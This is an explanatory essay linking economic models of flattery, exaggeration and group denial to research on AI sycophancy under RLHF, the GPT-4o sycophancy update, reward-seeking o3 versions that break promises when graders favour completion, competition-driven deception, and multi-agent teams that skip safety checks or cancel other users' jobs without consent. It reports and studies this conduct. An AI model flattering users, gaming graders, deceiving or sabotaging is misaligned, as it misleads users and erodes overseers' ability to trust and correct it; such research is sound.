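This is a simplified version of the model in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007), where claims have no upper limit. Exaggeration settles at a finite level because the penalty for lying rises faster than the size of the lie.

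Kartik and colleagues also studied what happens when lying carries no penalty but some listeners believe whatever they hear. Suppose a stock analyst wants investors' average estimate to be 10 points too high. Sceptical investors work out the truth, so the analyst can raise the average only by misleading the credulous ones. The analyst must exaggerate by 50 points if 20% of investors are credulous, and by 200 points if only 5% are. A more sceptical audience can therefore face more exaggerated claims.

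*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) shows that when a scale has a top, as most real scales do, people run out of higher claims to make. If referees exaggerate by 10 points on a 100-point scale, every student who deserves more than 90 will get 100, and so will some who deserve less. As the cost of lying approaches zero, almost everyone gets the top mark, so the exaggeration stops growing but employers can no longer tell students apart.

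In Kartik's model, the penalty for a lie depends on how far it is from the truth, and the truth stays fixed. If referees instead felt uneasy only about praising students more than their colleagues did, the ordinary level of praise would keep rising. With k at 0.1, it would rise by 10 points a round until it reached the top of the scale.

### Denial that spreads from the top

A group can also stop paying attention to facts that would hold it back. *Groupthink* (Bénabou 2013) models people who have a stake in a joint project and feel hope or fear about its outcome beforehand. When bad news comes, each can accept it or put it out of mind.

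Suppose five colleagues initially think a project has an 80% chance of being sound. If they all invest, each gains 10 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. One-fifth of each person's gain or loss comes from their own investment and the rest from their colleagues'. Investing costs 1. The outcome people expect affects their feelings now a quarter as strongly as the actual outcome will later. Then they learn that the project is unsound.

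| | Colleagues accept the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome a realist expects | 0 | −8 |
| Outcome a denier expects | 10 | 6 |
| Value of the extra hope | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Cost of denial | 3 | 3 |
| Better choice | Accept it | Deny it |

A denier spends 1 on investing and loses another 2 from that investment. In the right-hand column, a denier expects 6 rather than 10 because people who habitually suppress bad news can't fully trust their own optimism. Denial is still more attractive there, because a realist would have to face the damage that everyone else is about to do. When colleagues' overconfidence is helpful, as it may be in a sports team, the same reasoning implies that each person's denial makes denial less attractive to the others.

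Bénabou finds that workers tend to follow their manager into either realism or denial when the manager's mistakes hurt them more than theirs hurt the manager, as is usually the case. Unlike Prendergast's yes-men, these workers believe what they say. Bénabou cites evidence that mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, which suggests that their optimism was sincere.

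Denial in this model is a choice between two beliefs, so it can't grow without limit by itself. But a group in denial gives no weight to the facts, so r falls to zero in the moving-target model and nothing stops any drift in the leader's position.

### Where each kind of model stops

| Kind of model | Where distortion or escalation stops | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-men and the managers who pass on their reports | The superior's belief | The reward depends on closeness to that belief |
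| Experts who pander to protect a reputation | The answer the audience expects | Going beyond that answer doesn't improve the reputation |
| Cascades and herding | The choice colleagues have made | Nobody gains by going further than colleagues |
| Shared denial | The leader's belief | People suppress bad news but don't compete in optimism |
| Promotion tournaments and Chinese growth targets | A finite excess | The prize is limited, and people give up if the effort is too great |
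| Long hours or repression as proof of loyalty | A finite excess | The proof only has to deter imitators |
| Exaggerated claims | A finite excess | Larger lies cost disproportionately more, or the scale has a top |
| Subordinates chosen for their bias | A finite excess | The superior loses by choosing someone too biased |
| Public support for an unpopular policy | Unanimity | People can only choose a side |
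| Ethnic parties whose voters have fixed views | A finite excess | Parties only need to look committed |
| Ethnic parties whose voters follow them | Can run away | Parties change the views they compete to satisfy |
| Police chiefs who learn from each other's arrests | Can run away | Each treats the others' excess as what the government wants |
| A ruler who steers by false reports | Reports stop at the ruler's belief, but the damage can run away | Advisers never correct an earlier lie |
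| Dollar auction | Can run away | The next step costs the same at any price |

In the models of parties, police chiefs and bidders where escalation can continue without limit, how much is enough depends on what people have already done. The fitted model of Hamas and Fatah doesn't belong in any of these classes, because each group chooses only whether to attack.

### What can stop the process

The growing harm, risk and expense of more extreme acts limit escalation only if they fall on the person who decides how far to go. Most of the harm from repression falls on its victims, and Hitler removed even the legal risk for radical antisemites. A superior who pays subordinates' expenses or excuses their offences weakens this limit in the same way.

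A rival who has fallen far behind may give up, as Hamas seems to have done to some extent when Fatah was much more popular. However, *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022) describes three-bidder equilibria in which the bidder in last place keeps trying to leap to the front until the gap becomes too wide. Just before that point, the second-place bidder pauses to give the last-place bidder a better chance to overtake, so the contest can continue among all three.

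Pandering stops growing on one scale once everyone reaches the maximum, but competitors may move to another scale. Once both main parties in Ceylon had promised to make Sinhala the only official language, they competed over who would do it sooner. Similarly, once every student has the top mark, referees may start to compete by writing longer letters.

Independent measurement can stop the drift even if rivals don't give up and costs don't rise, but only if its standard stays fixed. Suppose auditors have the 10% weight that stopped the superior's drift at 9 units, but each round they also move their standard a tenth of the way towards the superior's current position. The drift then continues forever at 0.45 units a round, slightly less than half its original speed. The superior stays 4.5 units above the auditors' standard, so if the auditors report only this gap, the situation will look stable.

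People may also ignore an accurate measurement. In Bénabou's model, a group may want to silence whoever brings bad news, even though all its members would have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect dissent. Organizations therefore have reason to set up protections for whistle-blowers and critics before bad news arrives.

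## How training on approval produces agreement in AI models

AI language models have no wages or careers to protect, but many learn partly from people's approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They are often sycophantic, meaning they agree with the apparent view of a user or grader more than the evidence supports. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this training makes a model more sycophantic.

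### From people's choices to a score

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, and then trains on examples of good answers. In the next stage, people called raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a scoring function that predicts which answers people would prefer. In the most common version, the chance that raters prefer answer y to answer z depends on the difference between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

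P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

An answer that scores 0.5 higher than another should win about 62% of the time.

Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The optimization strength, β, sets how much the score matters relative to that penalty. In the ideal result, each answer's new probability is proportional to

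old probability × e^(β × score)

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 30% of the model's initial answers agree with it while the rest correct it. If agreeing answers score 0.5 higher, then at a strength of 1 the share that agree becomes

0.3 × e^0.5 / (0.3 × e^0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.41

| Optimization strength | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 5 | 84% |
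| 10 | 98% |

Raters who choose agreement only 62% of the time can therefore produce a model that agrees 84% of the time or more.

### When training increases agreement

Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the share of agreeing answers by

Cov(A, e^(β × score)) / average of e^(β × score)

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the model's original answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(β × score). If optimization is weak, the change is roughly

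β × p × (1 − p) × mean reward gap

Here p is the original share of agreeing answers, and the mean reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. In the example, the formula predicts that agreement rises by 10.5 percentage points at a strength of 1, close to the exact figure of 11.4. Agreement would rise by about half a percentage point in a model that originally agreed 1% of the time, and not at all in a model that never agreed, because training can't reinforce an answer the model doesn't give. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the same limit in simulations for any trait that happens to go with high reward.

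The average score gap between agreement and correction can be misleading when optimization is strong. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the tenth, which is more charming, scores 1. Agreement scores worse on average, and an optimization strength of 1 lowers the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 26%. But a strength of 5 raises that share to 86%, because the model now gives the charming answer most of the time.

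The difference in reward between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias as the average log-odds that they prefer the agreeing answer, taken over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, it scores agreeing answers higher on average if and only if this bias is positive.

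Even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, the reward model may not score it higher on average. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% give dangerous advice and win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

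Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find agreement more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter most when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes models more sycophantic.

### Testing the prediction

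Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer.

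They then tested whether these gaps predicted the effects of optimization. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the one to which the reward model gives the highest score is chosen. If 30% of answers agree with the user and agreement always scores higher than correction, choosing the best of four produces agreement 76% of the time, because all four answers are corrections only 24% of the time.

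In the experiment, a larger N made sycophancy more common on the prompts where reward models favoured agreement, and less common on the others. So optimizing for approval doesn't always increase sycophancy. But across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. Favouring agreement on a minority of prompts may therefore be enough to raise the overall rate.

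### Penalizing agreement

The simplest correction in the worked example is to subtract 0.5 from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Agreement then stays at 30%, whatever the optimization strength. When scores vary within each group, the penalty Shapira and colleagues derive is

(1/β) × ln(average e^(β × score) of agreeing answers / average e^(β × score) of correcting answers)

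or zero if this is negative. In the example with the charming answer, the penalty is zero at a strength of 1 and 0.54 at a strength of 5. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing agreement, this one changes the trained model least. It doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was before training.

They didn't test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Any such penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by using selective framing to endorse a false belief.

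In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) split the reward into five parts, including resistance to social pressure, faithfulness to the evidence and a penalty for generic agreement. Training on this reward reduced sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points on a separate test in which users hinted at a wrong answer. However, without a safeguard on length, the model drifted towards short, noncommittal answers, which avoid flattering the user but don't correct the mistake.

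### Yes-men who don't have to calculate

Prendergast's yes-man works out which report will please the manager. A language model can become sycophantic without working this out, because training makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as a process that selects among patterns of thought inside an AI model.

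The rater's belief corresponds to the manager's opinion. Like the manager, a rater may want the truth but have only their own judgment to check an answer against. Unlike a worker, who has no reason to keep flattering once the bonus ends, a trained model continues to flatter in conversations that nobody is rating.

The share of answers that agree can't exceed 100%, but this doesn't limit how extreme the agreement is. "You may have a point" and "You are a genius" could both count as agreement. Whether training also makes agreement more extreme depends on what raters reward.

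Suppose a model's enthusiasm for a user's idea follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some raters think the idea deserves an enthusiasm of 4 and take off 0.1 times the squared distance from that level. Others simply give 0.5 for each extra unit of enthusiasm. The formula for the ideal result of training gives these averages:

| Optimization strength | Raters reward closeness to their own view | Raters reward each extra unit |
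|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 25 |

When raters reward answers for being close to their own view, that view is the limit, as the manager's opinion is for a yes-man, but there is no such limit when they reward each extra unit. The answer of 25 is unrealistic because a model whose answers hardly ever go above 3 would give training nothing to reinforce at that level, although the model's range can shift gradually as training continues.

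The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the change, as long as developers keep the same starting model. In the first example, five rounds of training at a strength of 1, each starting from the latest model, would raise agreement to 84%, the same level as one round at a strength of 5.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

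A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose agreement scores 0.5 lower than correction on the primary signal but 1 higher on users' ratings. If users' ratings have 20% of the weight, agreement scores 0.2 lower overall, and training at a strength of 5 cuts the rate of agreement from 30% to 14%. If they have 40% of the weight, agreement scores 0.1 higher overall, and the same training raises the rate from 30% to 41%.

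Before the launch, OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process and went ahead. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it relied on much the same approval as the new reward signal.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking one.

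The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' theory, including their conjecture about people who rate answers to their own requests. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

### Do raters really prefer agreement?

Sharma and colleagues (2024), whom Shapira and colleagues cite, found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked again at this explanation using three large collections of human choices. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction or qualification. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives.

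| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters acting as users) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (real users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this preference was reasonable because it concerned true claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally like flattery. Even so, a model trained mostly on valid claims might learn that agreement is rewarded and agree with false claims too.

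A weak preference can also have a large effect after optimization. In HH-RLHF, when one answer agreed more than the other, raters chose it 59% of the time. If they had the same preference when users were wrong, optimization at a strength of 5 would raise agreement from 30% to about 72%, according to the formula from the first example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these human choices, so they could not check how much of the preference would carry over to a real model.

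Researchers trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, on users' requests from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, with another AI model as the judge. They chose 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and had an AI model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models whose judges emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the judges favoured the opposite values.

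That gap is small but was still growing, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, so the experiment doesn't show where it would have settled. The result also depends on the choice of values, since 20 values picked at random produced effects in both directions.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge still trains a model to agree if the judge's instructions reward agreement. A program that runs code or checks a proof can avoid this because it tests the answer without relying on anyone's opinion, provided the test measures what developers want.

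### Measuring sycophancy in current models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether models agree more when they know more about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The user's profile seems to make conforming easier, as the hint about the manager's opinion does in Prendergast's model.

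An outsider who sees only one report can't easily tell honest agreement from flattery. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, get around this by asking a model about the same claim many times, in prompts that express different degrees of belief but offer no new evidence. Two AI judges estimate how likely the user and the model each seem to think the claim is. For each claim, the researchers then fit

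log-odds of the model's apparent belief = constant + slope × log-odds of the user's apparent belief

The Pander Score is the average slope times 100. At a score of 0, the user's view makes no difference. At 20, the model's answer moves about a fifth as far as the user's view. If such a model treats a claim as 50% likely when the user is neutral, it will treat the claim as about 61% likely when the user seems 90% sure. At a score of 70, the 61% becomes 82%.

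Botas and colleagues tested 18 models on 349 claims. As of August 2026, leading models' scores in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When users instead gave the models a task that took the claim for granted, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. Botas and colleagues included only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, so the higher scores didn't just reflect ordinary obedience. A model that corrects a false claim in conversation may still write a report that assumes the claim is true.

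The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. Two AI models wrote the test prompts, and in conversation every model tested scored between 8 and 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. The score also covers only factual claims, so a model could score 0 and still praise bad poetry.

### Models that side with the grader

A model can become sycophantic without knowing that raters exist. But some models reason about how a grader will score them, which brings them closer to Prendergast's calculating worker. Researchers call a model reward-seeking when its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Such behaviour may still look good. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice.

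An honest model and a reward-seeking one act alike whenever the grader rewards what developers want, so researchers have to separate the two motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) did this by training copies of a model on invented documents. In one version of the documents, the grader rewards completing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave each copy a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

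The experiment used two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, one saved earlier and one later in a long run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| | Grader said to reward completing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the later version already broke its promise about 87% of the time, so learning that the grader preferred task completion changed little. Learning that the grader preferred honesty made the model keep its promise almost every time. Its honesty seems to have depended on what it thought would be rewarded, much as Eichmann's zeal might have depended on whose approval he wanted.

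The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral stakes. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference on choices such as single or double quotation marks. Their choices between two authorities that weren't graders, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. When Højmark and colleagues tried the method on models they had trained to favour a particular authority, it correctly identified that authority.

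These results don't show that every model becomes a reward-seeker. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the trend varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the study on the open model Olmo 3 that found no such effect.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking* uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to study natural selection, for a similar purpose. In its simulations, a trait that had no effect on reward still spread if it tended to accompany actions that raised reward. Reward-seeking could spread the same way, without being rewarded directly, if models that think about the grader tend to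 score better.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 problems. If they are all of one kind, a trick for that kind can earn a reward 1,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, each with its own trick, each trick can earn a reward only 10 times, while working out what the grader rewards may help with all 1,000. Reward-seeking could then overtake the tricks even if it was much rarer at the start.

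Developers often vary a model's training more to stop it from relying on a trick that works only in familiar situations. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each new grader wants will keep scoring well. To detect reward-seeking, developers need cases where they know the grader's preference differs from their own and where the model doesn't recognize the test. Some models did recognize such tests, and sided with users because they expected a grader to reward that choice.

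## Whether groups of AI agents meet the conditions for escalation

AI models increasingly work in groups. An AI agent may manage other agents, share a project with copies of itself or compete with another company's product. Training on approval can make a single model too agreeable, but escalation requires further conditions, such as a reward for outdoing rivals or a target that shifts in response to the agents trying to match it. Researchers have tested several of these conditions in AI systems, usually within a single conversation, task or round of training. Claims about what would happen over many rounds are therefore inferences from formal models of human behaviour.

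### Scoring answers against each other

Some training methods resemble a tournament. In group relative policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request and a grader scores each one. The training program then calculates

advantage = (answer's score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the best one has an advantage of 1.3. Once the model improves and its answers score 12, 14, 16 and 18, an answer must score 18 to have the same advantage.

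This rising bar doesn't by itself cause runaway escalation. An extra point adds about as much to an answer's advantage whether the group averages 5 or 15, just as a fixed bonus for each unit of lead is worth the same whatever an official's rivals do. If the grader rewards closeness to its own view, that view is still the limit. But small differences count as much as large ones, because scores of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 produce the same advantages as 2, 5 and 8.

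El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had a simulated audience pick winners instead. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and another AI model playing 20 different people chose between them. Training reinforced the message that most of the 20 preferred and discarded the other. The table shows results for a version in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

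| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

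Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gains weren't limited to a simulated audience.

In their headline figures, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different versions of the training. The version that raised sales by 6.3% raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. Their largest figure, a 189% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

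The experiment shows that competing for an audience can reward deception. Deception would keep growing only if one model's exaggeration made exaggeration more valuable to its rival, and El and Zou did not test this.

### What users reward

Developers compete for users much as parties compete for voters. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of about 400 people one of four versions of the same chatbot, to discuss policy or get feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test, simulated users repeatedly pressed each version to abandon its answers. The version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%.

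People rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the most sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary one. They therefore marked down restraint without marking down excessive flattery, which is one of the conditions that favour escalation.

They didn't reward excess either, and other users have penalized it. When Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made a chatbot more sycophantic in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

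On the other hand, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that most people chose a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and they felt understood. These results are compatible if people like roughly as much agreement as current products give them. Developers would then have a reason to match that level, as parties match the median voter, but no reason to exceed it unless users' tastes change.

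### Whether users' beliefs follow the AI

A superior's position drifts if subordinates keep delivering a little more than the superior wanted. A chatbot can affect a user's beliefs by choosing which evidence the user sees, even if it never takes a more extreme position than the user.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this with 557 people who had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, people stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot showed them more sequences that fitted the rule.

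Suppose someone thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers rising by two", and assumes that the chatbot picks sequences at random from those the true rule allows. If one in ten even sequences rises by two, then the chatbot is ten times as likely to show 8-10-12 under the narrower rule. Seeing it raises the person's belief in the narrower rule from 50% to 91% by Bayesian updating, and a second such sequence raises it to 99%. These updates are correct under the person's assumption, but the chatbot actually picked the sequences to fit the person's guess that the numbers rise by two, so they are not evidence for it.

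| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. But people became more confident in their guesses rather than more extreme, and confidence can't rise above 100%. The puzzle was also abstract, with little at stake.

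*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations of 100 rounds. In each round, a user states an opinion and the chatbot replies with a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true fact at random, and 60% of such facts favour the truth. A sycophantic one gives whatever evidence best supports the user's opinion, inventing it if necessary. Each reply changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so an undecided user becomes 99% sure of a falsehood after 12 more replies for it than against it. This happens in half the conversations with a chatbot that is always sycophantic, and almost never with an impartial one.

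Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still select the facts that suit the user. Warning users also helps only partly. Warned users are more vulnerable to moderate sycophancy than to constant sycophancy, which is easier to notice. These results come from simulated users who reason perfectly, and real users may do better or worse.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the main evidence against such spirals. It covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including investments and gifts to strangers. People first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, its advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it didn't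 drive people's choices further apart than no advice did. 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted that the advice would drive people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the answers outweighed the flattery. In the moving-target model, such information acts like a fixed standard that pulls the superior back. The number puzzle had no such standard because the chatbot controlled all the new evidence.

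A developer's target would change in response to its own models if those models changed what users like and the users' ratings then shaped the next model. There is some evidence for the first step, but the second is an inference. In the studies where most people chose sycophantic AI, one of which lasted three weeks, using such AI made conversations with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying.

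### What AI managers do with reports

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, put eight AI models into senior roles based on real institutions. When they acted as judges, only 2.9% of their rulings repeated a false statement that the models could check against the record. They did worse as committee chairs summarizing evidence from witnesses. Each witness's claim came with two stated limitations, and the chairs left out both for 20% to 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model.

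More caveats could be lost in a taller hierarchy. If each layer dropped 40% of the caveats that reached it, 78% would be gone after three layers. This is an extrapolation, because the committee chairs were a single layer.

In a third test, one AI agent recommended whether to accept an academic paper and a second made the decision. When three vague reviews opposed one detailed review, the final decision followed the majority 48% of the time. Telling the agents to judge the arguments rather than count votes lowered this to 28%. The models would have made some of those decisions after reading the paper alone, without the reviews. The second agent was supposed to decide independently, but before the agents received the extra instruction, it agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases, so it added hardly any distortion or correction.

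Xie and colleagues fixed the subordinates' reports in advance, so their experiment didn't test whether AI subordinates flatter AI managers. The subordinates might, because Botas and colleagues found that models go along with false claims more readily when carrying out a task than in conversation, and AI managers mostly assign tasks.

AI agents of equal rank also give way to each other. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had agents debate questions with known answers, using models that are now old. When two copies of Llama 3.3 70B disagreed about a common-sense question and one of them was right, they failed to settle on the right answer 86% of the time. With three copies, the figure was 49%. Both figures include debates that ended in disagreement. Without a judge, teams did best with a mixture of agreeable and argumentative agents. The agents conformed, as people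 do in a cascade, and did not outbid each other.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

In the example of managers whose trials were 70% reliable, a majority vote of eleven managers was wrong about 8% of the time because their errors were independent. Eleven copies of one AI model that always made the same mistakes would be wrong 30% of the time, as often as a single copy. If the copies all gave the same answer on half of the questions and erred independently on the rest, the majority would be wrong 19% of the time.

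Discussion among agents may not help. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that copies of one model did better when each corrected its own work alone than when they debated without guidance.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how closely copies of a model can behave alike. In its experiment, AI agents chose between two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. When nine copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that the larger server was working again, all nine chose it, so three jobs failed while the smaller server went unused. Giving each agent a different number, without saying what it was for, spread out the choices of two other models.

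Similar behaviour matters for escalation because a reviewer built from the same model as the worker may miss the same faults as the worker. If so, adding such reviewers would be a poor substitute for an independent standard.

### Teams in which nobody checks

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams of AI agents that had no rivals. The task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program could not both catch 95% of cases and stay within budget. Either one agent did all the work or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model.

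Programs built by teams caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two other models. But greater ability didn't always make teams worse. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients and to try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

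Officials like Greiser went beyond their instructions, whereas these agents kept to their own part of the job and did less than a single agent would have done. In the moving-target model, the agents' behavior corresponds to giving little weight to a fixed standard. Diffusion of responsibility could therefore let a drift continue if something else had started it, but the experiment did not test this.

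*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) added competition by giving each AI agent a different user and making the agents share a resource, such as a computing budget. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result on the computing task, compared with 64% for a single agent that served all the users.

Agents in larger groups mostly did nothing rather than compete harder. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some sabotage occurred, depending on the model. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Better procedures helped in some settings, such as a simulated clinic, where stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of Opus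 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent.

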